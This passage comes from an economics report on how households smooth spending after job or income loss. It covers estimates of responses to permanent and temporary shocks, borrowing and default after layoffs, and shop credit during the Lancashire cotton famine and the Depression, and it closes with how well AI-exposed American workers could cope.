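As in the United States, spending on nondurable goods fell by 8 to 13 percent after the last insurance payment. Gerard and Naritomi also attribute this drop to present bias, and they have some direct evidence. They interviewed 136 people applying for unemployment insurance, and most did not want all their benefits at the start, even though taking the money early would have been to their advantage. The most common reason they gave was that they wanted to control their spending.

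Severance pay helped more in Denmark. People there who received a large payment also spent more just before the job ended, but throughout the two years afterwards their spending stayed closer to its old level than that of people who got none. Danish workers could also count on monthly benefits for up to two years, so the lump sum did not have to last as long.

### Lasting pay cuts

A worker who keeps a job at lower pay has no layoff date for economists to study. They have to infer from income records which changes were lasting, and the usual method comes from Blundell, Pistaferri and Preston (2008). It treats each year's income growth as the sum of a permanent shock P and a temporary shock T, minus the temporary shock of the year before, which has now passed:

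income growth = P + T − last year's T

spending growth = φP + ψT

The unknowns are φ and ψ, the shares of permanent and temporary shocks (measured as percentage changes) that reach spending. Nobody observes P or T directly, but Carlsson and colleagues explain that next year's income growth helps to separate them, because income rebounds after a temporary loss but not after a permanent one. If spending fell this year in households whose income then rebounded, a temporary loss must have caused the fall. ψ is therefore the covariance of this year's spending growth with next year's income growth, divided by the covariance of this year's income growth with next year's.

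To estimate φ, the method uses income growth over three years, from last year to next year. This year's temporary shock starts and ends within that period, leaving only the permanent shock, so the same kind of ratio gives φ.

The estimates imply that spending changes by 0.64 percent for each 1 percent permanent change in income, and by 0.05 percent for each 1 percent temporary change. Kaplan and Violante report the same results as insured shares of 36 and 95 percent, where the insured share is the part of an income change that does not affect spending. The estimates apply to household income after taxes and benefits, so they leave out any help from the tax system. If one partner earns 60 percent of a couple's after-tax income and takes a lasting pay cut of 10 percent, the couple's income falls by 6 percent and their spending by about 4 percent.

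Economists have disputed both numbers. Kaplan and Violante applied the same method to simulated households that could protect themselves only by saving and borrowing, and found that they insured 7 to 22 percent of permanent shocks, compared with the estimate of 36 percent for real families. The simulated households match that estimate if the shocks fade very slowly instead of lasting forever. This explanation is plausible because, at an interest rate of 5 percent, a household's best response to a loss that shrinks by 5 percent a year is to cut spending half as much as it would for a permanent loss. It would mean that the real families had no protection against truly permanent cuts beyond saving and borrowing.

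The dispute over temporary shocks is about timing. The method assumes that spending growth depends only on this year's shocks. Cécile Commault pointed out in 2022 that a household may raise its spending after a windfall and then let it fall back a year or two later. If temporary shocks also take more than a year to fade, next year's income growth is related to both this year's shock and last year's. The estimate then mixes the rise in spending after this year's shock with the fall after last year's, which makes the reaction to temporary shocks look too small. Commault's solution uses only income growth far enough ahead to be unrelated to older shocks. But that income growth is only weakly related to this year's shock, so the estimates are imprecise.

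Carlsson and colleagues avoid that problem by using each person's whole income history. They find that spending changes by almost the full amount of a permanent income shock. This finding is based mainly on single people, who have no partner to share the loss, but the results were similar when they added couples.

The Swedish estimate for permanent shocks deserves more weight than the American one because it uses better income data and fits what theory predicts. However, it also counts durable goods, which households can most easily put off buying. The two estimates suggest that a sole earner left almost 10 percent worse off by ten years of smaller pay rises will be spending about 6 to 10 percent less than otherwise. That assumes each small loss is a surprise. A worker who sees the trend early should start cutting spending sooner.

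### Spending years after unemployment

People who have been unemployed may go on spending less even after their income recovers. Ulrike Malmendier and Leslie Shen (2024) studied this in American household surveys from 1993 to 2013 and grocery purchase records from 2004 to 2013. They built an index of the unemployment each household had lived through, its own or its region's, with more weight on recent years. Households with a higher index spent less and saved more than others with the same current income, wealth, job status and family situation. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (Kaplowitz, 2026) summarises these findings.

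Malmendier and Shen attribute this to pessimism, because people who have seen a lot of unemployment expect more of it and save for it. Kaplowitz argues that pessimism cannot fully explain it. When the American government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits in 2020, people who had held little money before losing their jobs spent 53 cents of each extra dollar, compared with 29 cents for those who had held more, although neither group was short of cash by then. Pessimism alone should make people spend less of each extra dollar. In his simulations, households that learn the value of saving by trial and error spend less on average but spend more of any extra money. The simulations fit both findings, but they do not show that people learn this way.

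The difference in spending could also reflect habits that Malmendier and Shen's controls miss, since cautious people may live in different places or work in different trades from others. But if the effect is real, it would distort the standard regression. Suppose a household's pay drops for a year and then recovers fully. If its spending recovers too, spending follows income closely and the elasticity is high. If its spending stays low, the elasticity is lower, so the household that suffered for longer would look better protected.

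### Why a small cut in spending can be costly

Raj Chetty and Adam Looney argued in 2006 that steady spending does not prove that a household has coped well. A household that loses income can spend less or find the money elsewhere, for example by selling tools, sending a child to work or putting off treatment for an illness. It will cut spending until cutting another dollar would hurt as much as the least painful way left to raise one. A family with slack in its budget can give up restaurant meals without much pain, so it has little reason to do anything drastic, but a family that already spends most of its money on food will do almost anything to avoid buying less.

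A simple calculation shows how much this matters. The extra value of a dollar in bad times is approximately

risk aversion × percentage fall in spending,

where risk aversion measures how sharply a household's well-being drops as its spending falls. If a comfortable family with a risk aversion of 2 cuts its spending by 20 percent, a dollar is worth about 40 percent more to it than before. If a poor family with a risk aversion of 8 cuts its spending by only 5 percent, a dollar is also worth about 40 percent more. (The two levels of risk aversion are illustrations, not estimates.) The families would gain equally from an extra dollar of benefits, but the poor family's elasticity would be only a quarter as high for the same loss of income.

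The Danish evidence fits Chetty and Looney's argument. Households that spent a larger share of their budget on groceries absorbed 19 percent of their loss by cutting spending, compared with 39 percent for the others. Their spouses' increased earnings covered 14 percent of the loss, and private transfers and other income, which can include gifts and loans from relatives and the sale of possessions, covered 26 percent. These households did not have more savings to draw on than the others. The gap between 19 and 39 percent is only about one and a half times its margin of error, so chance could explain it.

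The same caution applies to the Indian villages, where farmers kept their spending close to the village average partly by selling bullocks. A farmer who sells his bullocks to buy grain eats normally this year but may have trouble ploughing the next. In Osaka, wives and older children worked more when the father's pay fell, and the survey did not record how the extra hours affected their health or schooling.

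Tokyo's low food elasticity, 0.14 over half a month, is easier to interpret as real protection, because shop credit apparently carried no interest and wives did not take on extra work. But the account books could not record every sacrifice. If a machinist went back to the factory with a fever to avoid losing another day's wage, the books would show only that his income and his family's spending had hardly changed.

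## Can people who have lost their jobs borrow from formal lenders?

Some can, mostly by using credit cards and other credit lines they opened while employed. In American studies, those who borrow replace roughly 5 to 15 cents of each dollar they lose, close to the 13 sen per yen that shops in Tokyo covered over a fortnight. But only a minority borrow, and net borrowing across everyone who loses a job is close to zero. In Denmark, it made up only about 1 percent of lost wages. The poorest households are the least likely to get a loan, and many people with poor credit records stop paying the debts they already have.

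### Which households borrow

In *Borrowing During Unemployment*, Sullivan (2008) used interviews with about 20,000 American households between 1996 and 2004 to study unsecured debt, which is debt not backed by a house or car, such as card balances, personal loans and unpaid bills. To isolate temporary losses, he counted a spell without work only if it was involuntary, it lasted at least a month, and the household head was working again the next year. He used these spells as an instrument for lost pay, much as Ogasawara used sick days.

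Households in the poorest tenth, with total assets below $762, did not borrow. The next two tenths borrowed 11.5 to 13.4 cents for each dollar lost, depending on how Sullivan measured assets. He found little sign that richer households borrowed, and those with the most assets relative to earnings seem to have used savings instead. If a fifth of households borrow about 12 cents per dollar and the rest borrow nothing, the average is about 2.5 cents, so his results are consistent with studies that find almost no borrowing on average.

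The poorest households had little credit to use. Fewer than one in five had a credit card, and those who did had less than $800 of unused credit on average. A typical spell of unemployment cost about $10,000 in earnings. Lenders had refused half of those who had applied for credit in the previous five years. Households with the fewest financial assets cut their spending on food and housing by 31 cents for each dollar of earnings they lost. Sullivan could not rule out that some of them chose not to borrow because they feared the loss would last.

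Braxton, Herkenhoff and Phillips (2020), in *Can the Unemployed Borrow?*, used better records, linking credit reports from 2001 to 2008 to official earnings data for 31,000 people who lost jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with the same employer. Before the layoff, these people had unused credit worth 44 percent of a year's income on average. The fifth with the best credit scores raised that average considerably, since they could have borrowed more than a year's income. The middle fifth could have borrowed 27 percent of a year's income.

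Lenders mostly left this credit in place. Limits started at nearly $27,000, and a year after the layoff they were about $1,700 lower than those of comparable workers who had kept their jobs. Yet average debt did not rise. Roughly a third of the displaced workers borrowed more, a third reduced their debts or defaulted, and a third did neither.

Among people whose earnings fell, the fifth with the best credit scores increased their debts by 15 percent of what they lost. Some of them would probably have borrowed more anyway. When Braxton and colleagues compared people who lost more with people who lost less, the fifth with the best scores borrowed only about 5 cents for each extra dollar lost. The two-fifths with the worst scores reduced their debts. Of all the displaced workers who reduced their debts, 44 percent fell behind on payments in the year after the layoff, so lower debt was often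 not a sign of thrift. Braxton and colleagues count missed payments as another way to keep up spending, because a household that skips a $300 card payment has $300 more for groceries.

Sullivan found that people with few assets borrowed, while Braxton and colleagues found that people with good credit scores did. Both can be right, since a young worker who always pays on time may have a good score and almost no assets. Braxton and colleagues also counted credit lines secured on a home, which Sullivan did not count as unsecured debt and which the poorest households cannot get. Their sample includes people whose earnings stayed lower for years, whereas Sullivan deliberately left out most such people.

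### Why others find no borrowing

Hundtofte, Olafsson and Pagel (2019), in *Credit Smoothing*, found no rise in borrowing after job loss, even among people with plenty of credit left. They used data on income, spending, overdrafts and credit limits from an Icelandic personal finance app, covering 2011 to 2017. Icelanders usually pay off their cards in full and use overdrafts for longer borrowing. People who were out of work for at least four months cut their discretionary spending by about 8 percent but were no more likely than before to be overdrawn. Their cash and unused credit could have paid for about five months of discretionary spending.

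Caution about a lasting loss doesn't easily explain this, because average earnings had returned to their old level about 11 months after the job ended. Hundtofte and colleagues also simulated a similar loss of income in a standard model of present-biased households. The model predicted the fall in spending well, but also predicted that the amount borrowed would quadruple.

They suggest that earlier studies found borrowing because those studies did not compare each person's borrowing before and after the job loss. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Sullivan also measured the change in each household's debt. Other differences probably matter more. Icelandic unemployment insurance replaced up to 67 percent of pay for the first three months, so people had less lost income to make up, and Sullivan's definition of debt includes unpaid bills, which would not show up as an overdraft.

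The American half of their study is weaker evidence. They had no records of who had lost a job, so they compared credit reports across counties where employment had risen or fallen. Most people in a badly hit county still have jobs, so even if a third of those who lost their jobs borrowed, this method could easily miss it. Card balances are also a poor measure of debt. Someone who buys less with a card but stops paying off the full bill may show the same balance as before.

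People may postpone a bill more readily than they take on a new debt. During the American government shutdown of 2013, federal workers missed some of their pay but knew they would soon receive it. Hundtofte and colleagues cite a study of bank records in which these workers briefly delayed their credit card payments but did not borrow noticeably more on their cards. The Tokyo families did something similar when they left a grocer's bill until the next payday. Hundtofte and colleagues also cite a study in which people who were asked to imagine losing income expected to cut their spending by about as much with an interest-free loan as without one, so the cost of credit can't be the only reason people avoid borrowing.

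### A credit line opened in work and a loan sought out of work

Someone with a credit card can borrow on the day they lose their job, without an application or proof of income. Someone who applies for a loan the next week has to tell the lender that they have no wage. A simple calculation, with invented default rates, shows how much this matters. Suppose a lender pays 5 percent for its funds and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. To break even on a one-year loan it must charge a rate i such that

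(1 − d) × (1 + i) = 1.05,

where d is the share of borrowers who default. If 30 percent of unemployed applicants would default, the lender must charge them 50 percent interest. Most lenders would simply refuse, since a rate that high would make default even more likely.

Now suppose the lender opens credit lines for 100 people in work, knowing that five of them will lose their jobs. If all 100 borrow the same amount, and those five default at a rate of 30 percent and the others at 3 percent, the overall default rate is 4.35 percent. The lender can then charge everyone 9.8 percent interest. The 95 who keep their jobs pay slightly more so that the other five can borrow at a normal rate. A credit line therefore works partly as insurance, if the worker opens it before losing the job.

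The insurance gets more expensive if many people lose their jobs at once. If 20 of the 100 do, the break-even rate rises to 14.6 percent. A lender that has already promised a lower rate will want to reduce its risk by cutting unused limits, which American card companies can do at short notice. Total limits on American cards fell by about a quarter between 2008 and 2010, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Icelandic banks can in principle demand repayment of an overdraft at any time, but they rarely do.

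Braxton and colleagues found that credit limits barely change after a layoff, compared with the limits of other workers in the same year. This comparison can't detect cuts that lenders made to everybody, and the credit data end in 2008, so the finding does not show that lenders would maintain limits during a wave of layoffs.

Credit card limits have fallen recently even without a recession. FICO's *US Bankcard Industry Benchmarking Trends* (2026) puts the average limit at $7,063 in March 2026, 11 percent lower than in January 2022. FICO, which sells credit scores to lenders, also reports that customers with weaker scores owe 50 percent more than four years ago, while those with good scores are paying down their debts. The people most likely to need credit after a layoff therefore have less unused credit.

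### When borrowers cannot repay

In a companion study, Braxton and colleagues found that people borrow after temporary losses of income and default after permanent ones. The evidence on bankruptcy fits this pattern. Keys (2010), in *The Credit Market Consequences of Job Displacement*, followed Americans who were in or near their forties by 2004. Men who claimed unemployment insurance for the first time were 2.5 times as likely to go bankrupt around the time of the job loss as men who had never claimed it, or 10 extra bankruptcies per 1,000 job losses. They were still slightly more likely to go bankrupt two or three years later. The groups' bankruptcy rates did not differ before the job loss, which suggests that unemployment caused the bankruptcies. In the published version, Keys (2018) reports a more than threefold increase.

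Keys argues that households delay filing for bankruptcy because they cannot undo it or soon file again. A household that expects to find work may therefore borrow and wait to file until it knows how bad its finances are.

He then compared counties from 1980 to 2004 and found a similar number of bankruptcies per 1,000 lost jobs. The loss of 1,000 manufacturing jobs, which tend to be harder to replace, led to about 26 bankruptcies, three times as many as the loss of other jobs. When national unemployment was high, 1,000 job losses led to 40 or 48 more bankruptcies (his paper gives both figures). When it was low, they led to very few. Workers who lost jobs to AI in a recession would have lost jobs that are hard to replace when unemployment was high. But a 2005 law made it harder to go bankrupt in the United States, so job losses today may lead to fewer bankruptcies and more people leaving debts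 unpaid.

Defaulting on a formal loan has worse consequences than losing a shopkeeper's goodwill. Keys puts the fees for a bankruptcy at $500 to $1,500, and the bankruptcy stays on the person's credit record for up to ten years. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2017) report in *Bad credit, no problem?* that nearly all consumer lenders use credit reports and that employers increasingly check them when hiring. They found that removing an old bankruptcy from the report helped people to borrow but had no measurable effect on their employment or earnings.

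### Instalment plans, phone loans and a bank inside a shop

Newer lenders lend to some people whom banks refuse. With buy now, pay later, a shopper typically pays a quarter of the price at once and the rest in three instalments over six weeks, without interest. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2024* reported that 15 percent of adults had used such a plan in the past year, and that about a quarter of them had paid late, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Experian, a credit bureau, reported in May 2026 that instalment and single-payment loans from lenders outside the main banking system had grown by 21 percent in a year, and that a smaller share of the instalment loans had gone bad. Neither source reports how many of the borrowers had lost a job.

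*Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Tavneet Suri, Prashant Bharadwaj and William Jack, 2021) studies M-Shwari, a Kenyan service that lends small sums by mobile phone. The lender scores applicants on their phone and mobile money use, and lends only to those above a cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so a difference between them is probably due to the loans. About a third of those who qualified took a loan. Households that qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to go without something they needed because of a bad event, such as an illness. This is the closest modern parallel to the Tokyo finding. But most such events are brief, and someone with no wage would soon have little mobile money activity for the lender to score.

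In Mexico, Banco Azteca opened more than 800 branches in 2002, nearly all inside the shops of Elektra, an appliance chain with the same owner. It lent to people with informal jobs, accepted household goods as security and could draw on the chain's long experience of selling on instalments. *From Pawn Shops to Banks* (Ruiz 2013) compares places that had these shops with places that did not. After the bank opened, informal households kept their spending steadier and bought more durable goods, but the share that saved fell by 6.6 percent. Relying on credit instead of savings works well for a street vendor with an uneven income, but less well for someone about to lose their income permanently, who would be left with debt and no savings to draw on.

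| Credit | Who decides | What the lender knows | Cost | Length | On default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop credit, Tokyo | The shopkeeper | Job, payday and past bills | No stated interest | Two weeks to a month | No more goods on credit |
| Credit card | A bank, before the job loss | Credit record, income at the time | Interest, often 15% a year or more | Open-ended, with monthly minimum payments | Fees, debt collectors, damaged credit record |
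| Buy now, pay later | Software at the checkout | Past instalments, sometimes a quick credit check | None if paid on time | About six weeks | Often a late fee, no new plans |
| Phone loan, M-Shwari | Software | Phone and mobile money use, past loans | 7.5% fee | 30 days | No new loans, report to a credit bureau |
| Banco Azteca | Bank staff | Household's income and belongings | Interest, higher than at most banks | Months, in weekly payments | Possible loss of the pledged goods |

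Buy now, pay later and M-Shwari loans are closest in length to shop credit, so they too suit a gap of a few weeks. M-Shwari is expensive for anything longer, because its 7.5 percent monthly fee adds up to 90 percent a year. Checkout software also cannot detect that a customer has just lost a job, so a displaced worker can at first get credit more easily there than from a grocer who has heard the news. But a grocer can agree to wait another two weeks for payment, while an instalment plan usually charges the customer's bank card on the due date, whether or not a wage has arrived.

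### Arrears among workers exposed to AI

Nobody seems to have published figures that compare arrears between workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Hurlin and Pérignon's *The Safe-Tail Paradox* instead uses a stress test to estimate what would happen to a bank's loans if AI reduced its customers' incomes. They found that the borrowers whom credit-scoring models rate as safest are also the most exposed, because the models reward steady employment and high pay, and many well-paid office jobs are exposed. Braxton and colleagues found that these are also the people who have the most unused credit and borrow the most after a layoff. An exposed accountant may therefore be able to borrow far more than a Tokyo machinist could, and the bank may learn only later that the accountant will not earn the old salary again.

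Marte and Capurro (2025) reported that late payments on credit cards and car loans had risen by almost 20 percent in two years among Americans earning at least $150,000, faster than among people who earned less. White-collar hiring was weak at the time, but other causes, such as high interest rates, could explain the rise. Also, a 20 percent rise from a low level can still leave few people in arrears.

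Mortgage arrears show the opposite pattern. MNI's *Lower Income US Borrowers See Rise In Delinquencies* reports that the share at least 90 days late in the poorest areas rose from 0.5 percent in 2021 to 3.0 percent at the end of 2025, while arrears in the richest areas were still unusually low. Revell's *New York Fed finds credit card and auto loan delinquencies remain elevated* (2026) reports that 4.7 percent of all American household debt was in arrears in the second quarter of 2026, an overall improvement, although arrears on credit cards and car loans were still high. If AI has already made it harder for office workers to repay their debts, the effect is too small to show up in these totals.

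## What happens to shop credit when many customers lose income at once?

Shops seem to keep lending for some weeks or months and then stop, and some of them fail. A corner shop's borrowers live within a few streets and may all work for the same employer, so the shop cannot cover its losses in one city with profits from others, as a card company can. The evidence comes mainly from the cotton towns of Lancashire in the 1860s and from the United States in the 1930s. Most of it is eyewitness reporting, with almost no figures on what shops were owed.

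The Tokyo account books can't be used to tell what happens to shop credit when many customers lose income at once. The time effects in Ogasawara's regressions remove any loss that all 33 families shared. The families also kept their books at the end of Japan's fastest period of growth in the 1910s and 1920s, so he had no slump to observe.

### The Lancashire cotton famine

During the American Civil War, the Union navy blockaded southern ports and Lancashire's mills ran short of cotton. Boyer (1997), in *Poor Relief, Informal Assistance, and Short Time During the Lancashire Cotton Famine*, estimates that in the last six weeks of 1861 the mills used 38 percent as much cotton as before the shortage. Cotton use partly recovered, but by September 1862 it had fallen to about 15 percent of the pre-shortage level. By December 1862, nearly 500,000 people were living on public relief or charity, according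 to the University of Exeter (2020).

Edwin Waugh, in *Home-Life of the Lancashire Factory Folk during the Cotton Famine*, reported from Blackburn in May 1862 that several shopkeepers had for weeks taken in no more than their rent, and some had taken in less. After paying rent, such a shop has nothing left for its suppliers. The shopkeepers also had to pay rising local taxes for poor relief, although Waugh thought some of them needed relief themselves.

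In Preston he visited a shop that had almost nothing left to sell except a mug of buttermilk. A woman had run it while her husband worked as a spinner. When the mills stopped, both he and the shop's customers lost their wages. Over a few months the stock ran out, partly because she sold it on credit to poor neighbours and partly because the family ate it, and then they applied for relief. This is the clearest case of a shop that gave credit until it had nothing left, although illness and an accident had already weakened the family's finances, so the shop might have been in trouble anyway.

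Another Preston man, an unemployed weaver, had become a barber and charged a halfpenny for four shaves. Customers who owed him three halfpence or twopence, the price of 12 to 16 shaves, stopped coming because they were ashamed that they couldn't pay. Lending normally brings customers back, but here the debt kept them away, so the barber lost their business as well as the money.

Some shops received help from public funds. Blackburn's Guardians, the board that ran poor relief, employed more than 600 factory workers in stone quarries and on nearby land for a shilling a day. Half of each man's pay came in bread tickets, which went to the shopkeeper he owed most, so many of the men evidently owed money to more than one shop. If 600 men worked six days, the tickets would have brought bread sellers about £90 a week. Waugh doesn't explain whether a ticket bought new bread or reduced the old debt.

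Boyer compared weekly figures for cotton use with the number of people on relief in 23 districts, and found that workers typically applied for relief four to eight weeks after losing their jobs. He estimates that the median worker had less than £3 in a savings bank, enough to feed and house a couple with two small children for about four weeks. Shop credit, pawnshops and relatives together can therefore have supported most families for only a few more weeks.

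Kiesling (1996), in *Institutional Choice Matters*, argues that workers turned to public relief only as a last resort. She put the delay at up to 14 months, which would mean that savings, relatives and credit supported families for over a year. Boyer's estimate is more convincing, because Kiesling had counts of relief recipients for only two weeks a year and measured the delay from the start of the famine, although most job losses came in its second half. Neither Kiesling nor Boyer measured shop credit separately, and applying for relief did not mean that credit had ended, since the men in the quarries still had debts at the shops.

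Waugh wrote for a Manchester newspaper and chose cases of hardship, so his reports show that shops lent and failed but not how many did. None of these accounts includes a Lancashire shop's ledger.

### The United States in the 1930s

Detroit's workers were used to being out of work between jobs, and before the Depression their shops and landlords were used to it too. VCU Libraries' *Report, Flint, Michigan, November 17, 1934* (1934) quotes an investigator who said that workers used to owe several months' rent and groceries, but now came to relief as soon as their money ran out. Some men said that grocers and landlords had become less optimistic about their prospects and would no longer give them as much credit.

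The grocers gave credit for several months, much longer than the two weeks to a month that Tokyo shops allowed. This suggests that they could give credit to many customers at once as long as they expected the factories to rehire them. By 1934 they had lost that confidence, even though the two carworkers in the report who first applied for relief that autumn expected to be back at work by January. Part of the change may be that customers wanted less credit, since several men were pleased to have no debts and could turn to relief instead.

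All but a few shops in Prescott, a small town in Arizona, also stopped offering credit during the Depression, according to Dewey Born's history of the town's grocers. One exception was a company store for the Santa Fe railway. Lending may have been safer for a company store because the company knew who was still on its payroll.

The slump caused only part of the shift to cash. Hyman, in *credit at grocery stores*, describes chains such as A&P that offered low prices but no credit. Their customers could shop anywhere, while a family with a tab was tied to one grocer. A shop that has switched to cash competes on price, so it may have little reason to lend again when wages recover.

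Shop closures probably reduced lending further. Vickers found that larger and more productive American grocery stores survived the Depression at higher rates. In Rajasthan today, small shops lend more than large ones. If that was also true in the United States during the Depression, the shops that lent more were also more likely to close, but Vickers did not measure lending.

Studies of unemployed families confirm that they used credit but do not show how long shops allowed it. *Unemployment in the United States* lists debts at the grocer's, taking in boarders and sending children to work among the ways laid-off workers' families got by. The encyclopedia entry *Bakke, E. Wight* describes how jobless men in New Haven, Connecticut, used savings and credit and cut back on necessities during the Depression.

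European research has the same gap. Ogasawara summarises work by Peter Scott and James Walker, who found that British working-class families between the wars made wide use of clothing clubs and hire purchase (buying goods in instalments). But families with higher incomes spent more on both, which suggests that people didn't use them mainly to cope with lost wages. Sakari Saaritsa followed 142 households in Helsinki through 1928 and found that a household received more informal help when its own income fell. Like the Tokyo study, this doesn't show what happens when incomes fall across a whole district.

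### From unpaid tabs to cash-only sales

An example with invented figures shows why a shop can give credit to a few customers for a long time but to many for only a few weeks. Suppose a shop sells $5,000 of groceries a week, pays $4,500 for the goods, and spends another $300 on rent and the owner's living expenses. It has $3,000 in spare cash. Customers who lose their wages keep buying as before, but on credit, and everyone else pays.

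| Share of sales going unpaid | Cash in per week | Cash out per week | How long the $3,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4,900 | $4,800 | Indefinitely |
| 4% | $4,800 | $4,800 | Indefinitely |
| 10% | $4,500 | $4,800 | 10 weeks |
| 20% | $4,000 | $4,800 | Under 4 weeks |

The shop can keep selling on credit indefinitely only if unpaid sales are at most 4 percent of each week's total, which is its $200 weekly profit after rent and living expenses divided by its weekly sales. Above that, it loses cash every week, even if every customer will eventually pay.

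In Tokyo, wholesalers usually gave shops about a month to pay. On those terms, the shop in the example would still pay out $4,500 a week, for goods it received four weeks earlier. The credit would leave it with extra cash only if the wholesaler agreed to wait longer. If the wholesaler instead demanded cash on delivery, the shop would have to pay for both old and new deliveries for four weeks. That would cost an extra $18,000, six times its spare cash.

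The shop can solve this problem by refusing credit. If a fifth of customers have no wages and the shop stops supplying them, its sales fall to $4,000, its goods cost $3,600, and it again has $100 a week to spare once it has paid for earlier deliveries. Selling only for cash is the simplest way to do this, because the owner doesn't have to argue with neighbours about who deserves a tab. But then a customer who is ill for a week can't get credit either. A slump can therefore remove the protection against individual shocks that the Tokyo study measured, even for people who keep their jobs.

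Evidence for the last step in this chain is missing. Waugh described unpaid tabs, empty shops and takings that covered only the rent, and the Flint report described grocers who had stopped lending, but neither mentions a wholesaler demanding payment. Wholesalers may have waited for their money or cut shops off. A wholesaler that supplied only cotton towns would have had many customers unable to pay at once, just as its shops did, while one with customers across England could have afforded to wait.

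Other local creditors were in a similar position. In Blackburn, Waugh heard an old woman tell the Guardians that her three lodgers had no work and paid her nothing. Some cottages in Preston belonged to better-off workers who had lost their own wages and now needed the rent to live on. Selling belongings brought in little. One Preston family got 1s. 6d. for a bed that had cost 9s. 6d. Second-hand beds are always cheap, but with half the town short of money there were probably many sellers and few buyers.

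Poor relief had the same weakness because each district paid for its own. Boyer notes that the tax fell largely on property that depended on the cotton trade. Revenue was therefore hardest to raise where need was greatest. Relief averaged less than 1s. 6d. per person per week, although officials thought people needed at least 2s. to stay healthy. A magazine article of the time, republished by Dickens Journals Online, argued against raising the tax because small traders and shopkeepers could not possibly pay more.

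A district can share a common loss among its people, but only money from elsewhere can reduce it. Blackburn brought in such money by sending 20 of its quarry workers to jobs in Lincolnshire at 3s. 4d. a day, with half the wages going to their families at home. Each family received 1s. 8d. a day, more than the shilling a man earned in the quarry. A shop on their street would have gained more from those wages than from selling to the families on credit.

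### How concentrated will losses from AI be?

The cotton famine affected some towns much more than others a few miles away. In September 1861, about 2.6 percent of people in Bolton and Wigan were on relief, slightly more than in Ashton-under-Lyne, Blackburn and Preston. A year later, the figure was 4.3 percent in Bolton and Wigan and 15 percent in the other three towns. Adult cotton workers made up 18 percent of the population in Preston and 22 percent in Blackburn. Fewer people in Wigan worked in cotton, and Bolton had a more varied economy and relied less on American cotton.

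Short-time working also cut the incomes of people who were not on relief. Charles Tiplady, a Blackburn bookseller, wrote to The Times in April 1862 that over 10,000 people, a sixth of the town, depended on relief and at least 20,000 more were working about three days a week. Together these groups made up half the town, and shops were losing income from all of them at once. An online edition of Waugh's *The Cotton Famine* includes his letter.

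A town that depends on call centres could come closest to this. Suppose a fifth of a shop's sales are to the families of call-centre workers, and half of those workers lose their jobs when the largest employer closes. Then 10 percent of sales would go unpaid, and the shop in the example would run out of cash in ten weeks. If call-centre jobs there instead shrank by 5.3 percent, the share lost worldwide in nearly three years, only about 1 percent of sales would be at risk, and the shop could easily keep giving those customers credit. Sudden closures are therefore more dangerous than the gradual decline so far. Lancashire's shock was also sudden, as its mills lost most of their cotton within a few months.

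Office workers scattered across a large city are a much smaller risk to any one shop. Even if 9 percent of workers lost their jobs to AI within two years and each took a year to find another, about 4.5 percent would be out of work because of AI at the peak, only slightly more than the shop in the example could carry. Most of these workers also buy their food from supermarkets that never gave credit. They depend on credit card companies, which operate nationally and can cut many customers' limits at once.

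The effect of job losses on shop credit depends on where the workers live as well as where they work. Staff at a call centre in a huge city may commute from dozens of districts, so its closure would affect only one or two of each grocer's customers. In a small city with one big employer, the same closure could affect most of the customers with shop tabs on a street. Job counts by country or occupation don't show where workers buy their food, which a forecast for shops would need to include.

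People would also have less hope of recovery than in Lancashire, where they could expect the mills to reopen after the war, or in Detroit before the Depression, where the factories rehired. A grocer who believes the call centre has closed for good has less reason to wait for repayment. But displaced call-centre workers who move into other service jobs, as many have done, will have a wage again, though often a lower one.

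Indonesia's crisis in 1998, Argentina's in 2002 and the Covid lockdowns in Kenya and India would be closer comparisons for a city such as Manila than Blackburn in 1862 or Flint in 1934, because many people lost income at the same time in places where families still buy food on credit. Predicting what shops in such a city would do requires figures from those crises on how long shops lent and how many closed.

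## Which workers have savings, benefits or shop credit to fall back on?

Many of the American office workers whose jobs AI could take have savings, and most who lose their jobs can claim unemployment benefits. Freelancers and first-time job seekers usually cannot, and few of them live near a shop that sells food on credit. Many shops in Indian, Philippine and Kenyan cities still sell food on credit, but the workers there who are most exposed to AI probably earn more than the shops' usual customers. Findings on shop credit are therefore most useful for predicting how families with low, uneven incomes would cope, including the families of office workers who lose their jobs and end up driving a taxi or selling food.

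### American office workers

Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI tend to have more money to fall back on than others. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between AI exposure and net liquid wealth across 356 occupations that employ 96 percent of the workforce. They define net liquid wealth as total wealth minus unsecured debt and minus equity in homes, cars and businesses. Because this definition doesn't subtract retirement accounts, which often carry a tax penalty for early withdrawal, it may overstate what an office worker could spend in the first month without a salary.

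Employees who lose their jobs can usually claim unemployment insurance too, but its value depends on the state. Fortune (2026) reports that jobless workers used to be eligible for 26 weeks of benefits, but that Arkansas, Florida and North Carolina have cut this to 12. Benefits were originally meant to replace half of lost wages, but in many states they now replace 30 percent or less. A worker who earned $48,000 a year would receive $12,000 at half pay for 26 weeks, but about $3,300 at 30 percent for 12 weeks. States also cap the weekly payment, so benefits replace a smaller share of a high salary. Spending falls most sharply when benefits end, which happens sooner in states that pay them for fewer weeks.

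Many states also pay benefits late. A few weeks' wait for the first payment resembles the gaps that shop credit covered in Tokyo, because the household expects the money to arrive. An American office worker would probably cover the wait with savings or a credit card.

No federal law requires private employers to pay severance, so severance depends on the contract or the firm's policy. Manning and Aguirre review several studies of its effects on recipients. David Card and colleagues found that severance worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but did not lead to noticeably better-paid jobs. Figueiredo and colleagues found that losing a job made people 19 percent less likely to have permanent work within a year. The drop was significantly smaller for those who received a lump sum, and the money helped people who were short of cash twice as much.

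Highly educated workers may need more to fall back on, because they can lose a larger share of their pay. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2018 study by Braga in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20 percent of their wages and high-school dropouts lost 3 percent. Athey and colleagues found smaller losses among more educated workers in Sweden, so the pattern may differ between countries. Savings run out quickly when the loss is lasting. If a worker's pay dropped permanently from $48,000 to $36,000 a year, savings equal to two months of the old pay would cover the difference for only eight months, assuming the worker spent none of them while looking for the new job.

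### Exposed workers with little to fall back on

Averages hide a group of exposed workers who are badly placed to cope. To find them, Manning and Aguirre scored each occupation on four things:

- the net liquid wealth of its typical worker;
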